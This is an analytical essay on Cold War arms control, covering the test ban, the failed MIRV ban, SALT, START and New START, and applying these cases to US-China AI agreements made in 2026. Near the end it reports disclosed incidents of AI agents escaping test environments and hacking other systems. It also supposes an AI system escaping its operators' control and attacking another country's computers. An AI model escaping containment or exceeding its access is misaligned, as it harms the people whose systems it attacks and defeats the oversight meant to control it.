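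Even an agreement on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. The two sides had agreed to put sealed, unmanned seismic stations, known as black boxes, on each other's territory in place of foreign staff, but the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted eight to ten. They had not settled how the stations would operate or what inspectors could do. The United States wanted very elaborate inspection procedures, and the Soviet Union had shown no sign of granting the access these required. They also disagreed about peaceful nuclear explosions, which some American officials hoped to use for digging canals.

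Coe and Vaynman's trade-off fits the Soviet side of this dispute well. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A secret paper for Foster's agency in 1963 concluded that the main Soviet fear was military, because access to Soviet territory could give the United States more information about targets and so make a first strike more effective. The KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed valuable military secrets to the United States and Britain. Khrushchev was also right to suspect that the United States wanted more than verification, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to put "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union.

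The trade-off explains American resistance less well. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents were an obstacle only because neither side would accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. But the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing, and perfect inspections would not have changed their minds. Their condition for supporting the limited treaty was a vigorous programme of underground tests. In June 1963 Kennedy's advisers were reluctant even to publish their latest draft of a comprehensive treaty, because they feared the Chiefs would criticise it before Congress. A treaty with five inspections might have failed in the Senate.

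Kennedy and his senior civilian advisers wanted a comprehensive test ban, partly for competitive reasons. In July 1962 McNamara told Kennedy that such a ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in small, efficient weapons. A leading country can therefore seek deeper limits to preserve its advantage. In April 1963 McNamara argued that the risk to the United States was greater without a treaty than with one.

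Verification better explains why the comprehensive ban failed. American leaders made real concessions to get one, but the two governments could not agree on a number of inspections that Washington thought sufficient and Moscow thought safe. Still, the gap between their numbers was small by 1963, and a president with less opposition at home might have tried harder to close it.

### A ban on MIRV flight tests

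A MIRV ban was easier to check in one important respect, because no military would rely on MIRVs without flight-testing them. According to Kieninger, American intelligence concluded in July 1968 that it could detect these tests but could not tell later which missiles carried MIRVs. A ban without inspectors therefore had to begin before either country had finished testing.

Cheating would have been difficult because developing a MIRV took many test flights. Suppose a secret Soviet programme needed 20, fewer than the 28 that the United States had made or scheduled by June 1969. Even if American radars and satellites had only a one in five chance of recognising each flight as a MIRV test, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 1 per cent. The main difficulty was that a test of an unguided cluster of warheads could look like an early MIRV test, and American officials argued over which of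 the two the Soviet SS-9 tests were. A ban on testing any missile with more than one warhead would have removed most of the doubt.

President Johnson had left open the possibility of a MIRV ban. The instructions his administration prepared for the talks in August 1968 did not propose one, for fear of a fight with the military, but told the delegation to refer any Soviet proposal for a ban to Washington. Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked on the talks, later argued that Johnson would have been prepared to propose a complete ban himself. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks, and Nixon won the election that November. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. In this case, the change of president probably made an agreement less likely.

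Nixon received plenty of advice in favour of a MIRV ban. In May 1970 John McCloy, who chaired a committee of outside advisers on arms control, told him that American intelligence could safely monitor bans on both MIRVs and missile defences without on-site inspection. The State Department, the arms control agency and Kissinger's own scientific advisers agreed. Even Laird had accepted in June 1969 that a MIRV ban was in America's interest, though he changed his mind by September.

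The military disagreed. The Joint Chiefs had insisted since 1967 that a test ban would need inspectors, and in 1969 they objected that a moratorium would mean trusting "an unpredictable adversary". The Pentagon also doubted that it could track Soviet missile defences, and wanted MIRVs in case the Soviet Union built more of them than it admitted. This was a serious objection, but it concerned limits on defences, which the ABM Treaty later relied on satellites to verify.

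When the negotiators met in Vienna in April 1970, each side offered a MIRV ban that the other was almost certain to refuse:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspections | Required | None |

Each offer protected the country that made it. The United States had nearly finished testing, so under its own plan it could have kept making and storing MIRVs, while the Soviet Union could not have developed any. The Soviet plan would have let Soviet engineers catch up and relied on a production ban that nobody could check from outside. Neither side offered to ban testing and deployment without requiring inspectors, the version that McCloy's committee thought safe.

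McCloy complained to Nixon in June that the demand for inspectors exposed the United States to criticism that its proposal was unreasonable. American engineers finished their main series of tests that summer, after which the Soviet Union had little reason to accept a ban on tests alone. Kieninger sees a last chance in July 1971, when Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, asked about a complete ban on missile defences. Such a ban would have removed one of the main arguments for MIRVs, but Nixon refused to pursue it.

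A verifiable ban might have been possible even after deployment. The two sides could have assumed that every missile of a type tested with MIRVs carried them, as under the counting rule SALT II later used, and then retired those types. In 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed in principle to a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, so both governments evidently thought they could count such missiles well enough. But by then a ban would have meant giving up hundreds of new missiles, which was far harder politically than cancelling a test programme.

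### Nixon's and Kissinger's motives

Nixon had decided against a MIRV ban before the talks began. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". He also forbade Gerard Smith, his chief negotiator, to present a plan for stopping all new strategic weapons, including MIRVs and missile defences. Kissinger told Nixon that a moratorium on MIRV tests would limit his options.

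The White House offered a ban only because of pressure from Congress. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. Kieninger argues that the White House designed its proposal to satisfy Congress while ensuring that the Soviet Union would refuse. He reports that Kissinger added the requirement for inspectors to bring about that refusal, and left production out of the ban to make it doubly certain. Coe and Vaynman also found that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

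Michael Krepon reaches a similar conclusion in his 2016 Arms Control Wonk blog post, *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*. He thinks that concern about verification played a part but was "hardly decisive", and that hard-liners in both capitals wanted to keep their freedom of action. He also doubts that Nixon was simply giving in to the Pentagon, since Nixon was willing to offend the same people by opening relations with China and giving up a nationwide missile defence.

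It is less clear whether Nixon and Kissinger hoped for a lasting lead or were trying not to fall behind. Laird wrote in 1985 that MIRVs were a cheap answer to the Soviet build-up when many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending. Kissinger called them "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". Both men were defending their decisions years later, but the Soviet Union really was overtaking the United States in launchers. Kieninger also has good evidence that they hoped for a lead, especially Kissinger's remark to senators about confining the competition to technology.

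Kissinger's behaviour in 1973 suggests that he wanted to keep that lead. By then he worried about what Soviet MIRVs would do to American missiles in silos, and he warned a colleague that without limits on those MIRVs "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had already deployed. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

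In 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he regretted not having thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs when the talks began. Krepon does not believe that Kissinger failed to foresee them. Records from 1969 support Krepon, as they show that Kissinger had heard Smith's warning about the shift to warheads and summarised it himself.

On the American side, lack of will explains the failure of the MIRV ban much better than difficulty with verification does. Advisers had told Nixon he could verify a ban without inspectors, but he asked for inspectors anyway. This fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's model, in which rivals reach an agreement whenever outside monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. They could answer that the Pentagon did not think the monitoring was good enough. But Nixon had ruled out a ban before his negotiators could find out what monitoring the Soviet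 Union would accept.

### What Soviet records could settle

None of this proves that a MIRV ban was achievable. William Hyland, a close aide of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs "the key decision in the entire history of SALT I" and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced a ban through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. Soviet negotiators did not raise MIRVs in the first round of talks in 1969. Smith's delegation thought the Soviets might be waiting for the Americans to speak first, since the Americans were much closer to deployment. The Soviets might equally have wanted time to develop MIRVs themselves.

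The most useful evidence would be the instructions that Soviet leaders gave Semenov for April 1970 and the advice those leaders received from the defence ministry and the missile designers. If Semenov had permission to accept a ban on flight tests once the Americans dropped their demand for inspectors, then Nixon passed up a real chance to stop MIRVs. If Soviet leaders had already decided that they must test their own MIRVs first, the two governments shared the blame, and a more willing American president would probably have failed too.

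The most relevant records on the test ban are those of the Soviet leadership from December 1962 to July 1963. They might show whether Khrushchev's colleagues would have accepted five inspections, and whether they objected to what inspectors might see or to making another concession so soon after Cuba. Evidence that they feared inspectors would see particular missile sites would support Coe and Vaynman's argument. If the leaders mostly discussed China and Germany, the dispute over the number of inspections may have been partly an excuse, and the case that verification was the main obstacle would be weaker than it looks from American documents.

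## Whether narrow agreements led to broader ones or relieved the pressure for them

Supporters of the test ban and SALT I defended the gaps in them as temporary. On this view, a narrow agreement gives negotiators rules, institutions and habits they can use for a broader one. A post in the newsletter The Option Space calls the hotline and the test ban "scaffolding" for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and for SALT I. The opposing view is that a narrow agreement relieves the pressure for a broader one, because people stop demanding more once the most visible harm has ended.

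If narrow agreements are first steps, later treaties should reuse parts of earlier ones, such as definitions, counting rules and ways of checking compliance. If they relieve the pressure for broader agreements, public concern and diplomatic effort should fall soon after the harm that prompted the agreement stops, even though the weapons keep improving. An agreement could do both, reducing public support for further limits at first and helping negotiators years later.

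### Public concern after the test ban

Americans quickly lost interest in nuclear weapons. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) reports that 64 per cent of them named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 attended in the spring of 1964. Euphoria over the treaty seems to have weakened the campaign for disarmament, while weapons programmes continued. The Joint Chiefs had feared that it would instead weaken support for defence.

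But the treaty was not the only possible cause. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted the new mood in January 1964 and also mentioned the end of the Cuban conflict and better relations with the Soviet Union. Two polls six years apart are not enough to separate these causes, and by 1965 Americans were also worried about the Vietnam War.

Protest declined later outside the United States. Anti-nuclear Easter marches drew about 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 and half a million in 20 countries in 1964. This growth suggests that the end of fallout was not enough to send protesters home. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* dates the decline from the mid-1960s. It attributes the decline to exhaustion after a decade of campaigning and to a belief that the test ban and détente, the easing of tension between the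 superpowers, had ended the danger.

### Fourteen years without serious talks

In 1985 the National Academies concluded that the treaty had reduced "domestic and international pressure" for a comprehensive test ban by stopping American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. They found that, as a result, there was little serious effort to get one until 1977, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain reopened talks after 14 years.

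In the meantime, diplomats had moved to other arms control subjects, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its preamble recalls the pledge in the 1963 treaty to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and its Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race. Many countries without nuclear weapons considered the lack of progress on a comprehensive test ban a breach of that promise, and some criticised the superpowers for it at review conferences in 1975 and 1980. The claim that international pressure fell therefore needs qualifying, because although the 1963 treaty may have calmed the public, it also gave other governments a written promise to cite.

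The next limit on testing owed little to pressure of any kind. Nixon and Brezhnev had a summit planned for mid-1974, SALT II was not ready, and Nixon wanted a foreign-policy success during the Watergate scandal, so they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Academies, a limit this high avoided the old disputes over inspections and allowed plenty of testing. The Poseidon missile's warhead yielded only 40 to 50 kilotons, so designers could still test a weapon like it at full strength. Together, the two countries conducted 43 tests in 1974 and 50 in 1978.

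Negotiators never lowered the threshold, although its supporters had hoped they would lower it step by step to zero. Some advocates of a comprehensive ban had warned that a threshold would be hard to remove once it was in a treaty.

A companion treaty of 1976 was a more useful precedent. It covered peaceful nuclear explosions, which Soviet engineers wanted to use to dig canals, and it let foreign observers bring instruments to the site of large group explosions. By signing it, Soviet leaders accepted on-site inspection in principle, 13 years after Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three visits a year.

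The talks that President Jimmy Carter began in 1977 went much further. Negotiators drafted most of a comprehensive treaty and agreed that the United States and the Soviet Union would each have ten unmanned seismic stations on their territory. The Soviet side had offered three in 1963. The United States also dropped its demand for a fixed number of compulsory inspections. Instead, any country could ask for an inspection, and the suspected country would have to agree or explain its refusal. American officials had concluded that a country that was cheating would never admit inspectors to the site of a violation, so a refusal would itself be informative.

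This progress supports the idea that negotiators build on earlier work. But the unmanned stations came from the failed talks on a comprehensive ban, not from the limited treaty reached instead, so useful earlier work can also come from a negotiation that fails.

Carter's talks then suffered from competition with SALT II. He needed senior military officers to support SALT II in the Senate, and many of them worried about a test ban, so his administration put off the difficult decisions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, neither treaty had much chance. President Reagan opposed a comprehensive ban, and in 1982, when 111 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for steps towards negotiations, only the United States voted against it.

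### The 1996 treaty and testing in 2026

The superpowers stopped testing before they had a comprehensive treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. Multilateral negotiations on the treaty began in 1994.

The 1963 treaty did contribute something to the talks of the 1990s. A majority of its parties could amend it, as long as the majority included the three original nuclear powers, and in January 1991 its members met to consider turning it into a comprehensive ban. The United States and Britain blocked the change, but St. Louis Public Radio (2013) lists the members' support for conversion among the developments that led to the later talks. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more, since it removed much of the demand for new warheads.

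The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it. The negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that it would hinder the modernisation of American weapons and that rivals could cheat undetected. Opponents of a comprehensive ban had made similar arguments in 1963.

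By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. (The Council also lists Indonesia, which ratified in 2012.)

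Even so, only North Korea has openly tested this century, most recently in September 2017. Kimball (2025) argues in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the taboo on testing makes advanced new warheads harder to develop. If so, the CTBT restrains improvements in weapons, which the limited test ban did not do. The treaty's effect is clearest for China and France, which held their last tests in 1996, the year they signed. The United States and Russia had already stopped testing.

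In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and the United States had conducted none by late September 2026. It has accused China of a very small test at Lop Nor in June 2020, and both China and Russia of low-yield testing. Nobody has independently confirmed these accusations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and data from the treaty's monitoring network on the Lop Nor event are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections might settle the matter, but the treaty allows them only after it takes effect.

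Governments are looking for substitutes. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off buried chemical explosives in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for its warheads. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the United States is also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. But American support for the treaty itself has weakened. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution on it, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Russia blames the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect, and that the voluntary halt to testing is now in doubt too.

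### From SALT I to START I

The missile agreements look more like a series of steps. The Interim Agreement committed both countries to continue negotiating, and the next round of talks opened in November 1972, only six months after the signing.

| Agreement | Main limits for each country | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers at existing levels | National technical means |
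| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | 2,400 launchers and bombers, later 2,250; warheads per missile | National technical means, with rules for counting MIRVed missiles |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections added |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 launchers and bombers; 6,000 warheads | On-site inspections, including checks on warheads |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed launchers and bombers; 1,550 deployed warheads | On-site inspections, including checks on warheads |

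SALT II kept the 1972 promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and used the same joint commission for disputes. Its equal ceilings met the demand Congress had made when it approved SALT I. Its rule of counting missiles by how they had been tested let negotiators limit warheads without inspectors.

START I at last capped warheads, 19 years after SALT I. It assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors could check that selected missiles carried no more. Covers hid the warheads' design, which reduced the conflict between verification and secrecy. The limit of 6,000 was looser than it looked, because a bomber without cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried.

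START I therefore took many of its definitions from SALT and its model for inspections from the INF Treaty. But these inherited parts do not explain when governments agreed. The SALT definitions were already available when talks on strategic reductions opened in June 1982, yet the two sides made little progress. Late in 1983, after new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, the Soviet delegation refused to set a date for the next round. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in December 1987, with the SALT rules hardly changed, he signed the INF Treaty, which let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases.

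### Why stockpiles fell after 1986

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at more than 60,000 warheads in 1986. By 2013 the nuclear states had just over 10,000 in military service, plus several thousand retired American and Russian warheads waiting to be dismantled, according to Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*. The United States and Russia made nearly all the reductions.

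Much of this fall happened although no treaty in force required it. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, from about 22,200 warheads to about 11,000, but START I took effect only in December 1994. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its land-based battlefield nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts the following month. Neither leader asked for inspections, and none of the SALT or START agreements covered these weapons. Some of the other early reductions may have been made in anticipation of START I, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July 1991.

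Gorbachev also acted alone on nuclear testing. He declared a halt in 1985, and the Soviet Union held no tests in 1986, while the United States held 14. The halt ended in 1987 without the United States having joined it. When he reduced Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991, the United States also made reductions, partly because the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe and short-range weapons there had lost their purpose.

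The ABM Treaty is the agreement most likely to have helped with the later reductions. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles if Reagan confined his missile defence research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Soviet leaders later dropped this condition, but the Russian parliament set a similar one for START II, a treaty signed in 1993 that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The parliament made its approval depend on the survival of the ABM Treaty, and Russia abandoned START II in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

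A ban on land-based MIRVs, which the two governments had failed to agree on in 1970, later came close to taking effect but failed partly because the 1972 ABM Treaty had ended. This is better evidence that one treaty depended on another than the fact that START I came after SALT I. Still, the number of deployed warheads continued to fall after the ABM Treaty ended in 2002, so the reductions did not depend on it alone.

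### The expiry of New START

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, about an eighth of the American total in 1986, though it counted each bomber as one warhead. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped exchanging data. American officials judged that Russia did not greatly exceed the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

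The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. There had already been a 17-year period when no treaty in force limited either country's long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, SALT II never took effect, and START I took effect only in 1994. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) calls the 2026 expiry the first time since 1972 without a treaty limit on strategic nuclear weapons, and *After New START* (2026) makes a similar claim.

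For the first nine of those years, the two governments largely kept to the expired and unratified limits, until Reagan gave up SALT II in 1986. They also largely kept to the unratified 150-kiloton limit on tests. This restraint is good evidence that agreements create habits, but the habits did not stop the growth in warheads. Benson (2026) writes in *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* that the treaties since the SALT talks "largely precluded an unrestrained buildup". This is fair for the number of launchers and for the years after 1991, but hard to accept for 1972 to 1986, when the two countries' strategic warheads more than doubled.

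Voluntary restraint might have continued in 2026 as well. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the proposal sounded like "a good idea", but he apparently did not reply before the deadline, and then asked for a new treaty instead. By November there was still no successor treaty.

MIRVs would again be the quickest way to expand the missile forces. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead, but about half could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads on land and could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines, though the theoretical maximum for submarines is higher. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. These changes would take months or years.

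The wider diplomatic structure is weaker too. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail, even after its chair had cut the draft to the most basic principles. Perry World House (2026) doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to three major nuclear powers. China rejects limits on its smaller arsenal and suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Russia says it will not discuss nuclear weapons separately from the rest of its relations with Washington. Cold War negotiators largely kept such disputes out of arms talks, but that practice did not last despite fifty years of treaties.

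### What the order of treaties can prove

When one agreement follows another, both may have the same cause. Détente helped to produce SALT I and the 150-kiloton limit, and Gorbachev's policies helped to produce the INF Treaty and START I. Copied clauses or methods are stronger evidence of influence than timing, but they show only that the earlier agreement made the later one easier to write, not that governments would have failed to reach the later one without it.

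Examples of first steps are also easy to pick in hindsight. Treaties in 1967 and 1971 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the seabed, but neither led to limits on missiles. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missile that no earlier agreement had limited. Narrow agreements are therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for broader ones.

The claim that the test ban relieved pressure has a similar weakness. Even if the treaty calmed the public, it prevented a comprehensive ban only if continued protest would have won one. Protest was already strong before 1963. In late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the testing moratorium to continue, yet four more years of negotiation did not produce a comprehensive treaty. Further pressure might have closed the small gap over inspections, but it would also have had to overcome opposition from the Joint Chiefs and doubts in the Senate.

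The calm was not permanent either. The sociologist Meyer writes that campaigns against nuclear weapons recur in waves, and argues that they helped support some restraints on the arms race. In June 1982, almost twenty years after the superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere, as many as a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. They were reacting to new missiles and to Reagan's talk of nuclear war, so dangers other than fallout could also lead people to protest.

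## What AI shocks have produced so far, and what a larger one might

By December 2026 the United States and China had joined several statements and arrangements on the dangers of AI, but none limited how powerful an AI system either country could build. In this respect they resemble the 1963 hotline more than the test ban, which at least prohibited something the United States and the Soviet Union had both been doing.

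An AI shock is an accident, an attack or a sudden advance that makes the dangers of AI vivid to leaders and the public. The shocks so far have been mild. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed millions of people how well a program could write, and in 2026 AI companies disclosed several alarming incidents. Neither was nearly as severe as the Cuban Missile Crisis, so forecasts about a severe AI shock have to rely partly on disasters in other fields.

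### From Bletchley Park to Shenzhen

| | What it limits | Binding | Verification | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing | No | None | All development and use of AI |
| US-China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | No | None | AI in early warning, intelligence and all other military work |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | No | None | All development and use of AI, and the choice of what to report |
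| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Major military action without a human involved | No published text | None announced | Smaller actions, AI's role once a human has approved an operation, and all development |

ChatGPT contributed indirectly to the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the months after ChatGPT's release, prominent researchers and company heads warned about AI in public, and an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The British government announced the summit that June. At the summit, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration warning that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and keep meeting.

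The later summits produced nothing stricter than the declaration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that China and dozens of other countries endorsed.

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made the nuclear statement at a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024. Its main commitment was "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). For the United States it had little depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the Pentagon had adopted the same policy in 2022. Xi's participation was new. No particular shock preceded the statement, and neither leader has any obvious wish to hand this decision to a machine.

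### The September channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh of the visit's eight results. The two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese and American texts side by side. They are almost identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

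In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

The superpowers were more precise in a similar agreement of September 1971, negotiated during the SALT talks. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. This gave officials some guidance on whether to notify the other side, which the published AI texts do not yet provide.

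Lonergan prefers to evaluate the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not restrain AI development in either country, change the balance of AI power between them, or provide for enforcement or verification. By that standard, the channel might be useful. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and attacked computers in the other country, a quick explanation could keep the victim from treating the attack as deliberate.

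But a channel works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two militaries were still working on this problem in September 2026, when they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which quotes Wang, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

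### The understanding in Shenzhen

The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out fairly practical aims for the November dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

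Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no results from the AI dialogue. Its account of AI covers only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control", and does not mention military action. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

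The most specific result comes from Bessent, who described it to the television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

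These are different commitments. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while under the third a general could approve an operation and then let AI choose every target in it. A human can be "involved" by approving recommendations too quickly to examine them. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the United States gave up little or nothing on the narrower readings.

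*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Outsiders would have difficulty checking compliance because a drone looks the same whether a person or a program selects its targets. Records of who approved an attack might show whether a person was in charge, but they would also reveal how a military plans and commands its operations.

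Responding to the worry that rivalry over AI would undermine the understanding, Bessent also said that it had "nothing to do with competition". He added that American companies had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies could rent. The American government therefore pursued safety talks and competition separately. Kissinger had praised SALT I for confining the competition to technology. Bessent claimed less for the Shenzhen understanding, which does not seem to steer the competition in any direction.

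### Whether the 2026 incidents prompted the talks

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. At least some of OpenAI's incidents were public before the September summit ended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) links the words "AI-related incidents" to an earlier story about them.

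The timing makes the channel look like a response. Prominent people in technology and politics had also spent the previous weeks calling for stricter regulation, and one would expect governments to create a channel specifically for incidents after incidents had occurred.

But neither government has publicly cited the incidents as its reason. Bessent said before the summit that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, and compared AI to other cross-border activities. The proposal came up in New York, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations. The teams were preparing for a summit at which both leaders wanted results, so they had reason to agree on something even without an incident.

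The main ideas also predated the incidents. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The Shenzhen understanding takes a principle that the 2024 statement applied to nuclear weapons and extends it to other military action.

The incidents therefore preceded the September measures, but there is no good evidence that they caused the measures. They may have helped officials settle on an incident channel, since real incidents make one easier to argue for. Dated drafts of the American proposal would help show what effect the incidents had. If officials had suggested the same channel before the first disclosures, the incidents probably affected only how quickly the governments agreed. The idea of the 1963 hotline also predated the crisis that prompted it.

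### How Chernobyl produced two conventions in five months

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is a useful comparison because it quickly led to binding agreements between rivals. Soviet officials did not tell other countries about it at first. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive material that had blown in from abroad, and that evening the Soviet government admitted there had been an accident.

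The diplomacy then moved fast:

1. On 5 May the leaders of the main Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents.
2. On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt warning and assistance in a televised speech.
3. Experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna from 21 July and finished two drafts by 15 August.
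4. Governments adopted both conventions on 26 September.

The first convention requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. The country must give the time, the place, the nature of the accident and, where it can, the likely cause. The second convention sets out how countries ask for and provide help in an emergency.

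Governments could work quickly partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Governments had shown little interest in making them binding, but the accident changed that, much as the Cuban crisis increased interest in a test ban that negotiators had already drafted. The IAEA also gave governments a place to negotiate and an organisation to run the system.

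Soviet leaders had a reason to cooperate too. They had lost credibility by hiding the accident, and the Swedish measurements showed that they could not expect to hide another. They gave up little by promising to report accidents that neighbours would detect anyway. The conventions also did not require any country to close a reactor or build a safer one.

They mostly did not cover weapons either. Reporting was compulsory for accidents at reactors and other listed facilities, including military ones, but voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers said they intended to report weapons accidents as well.

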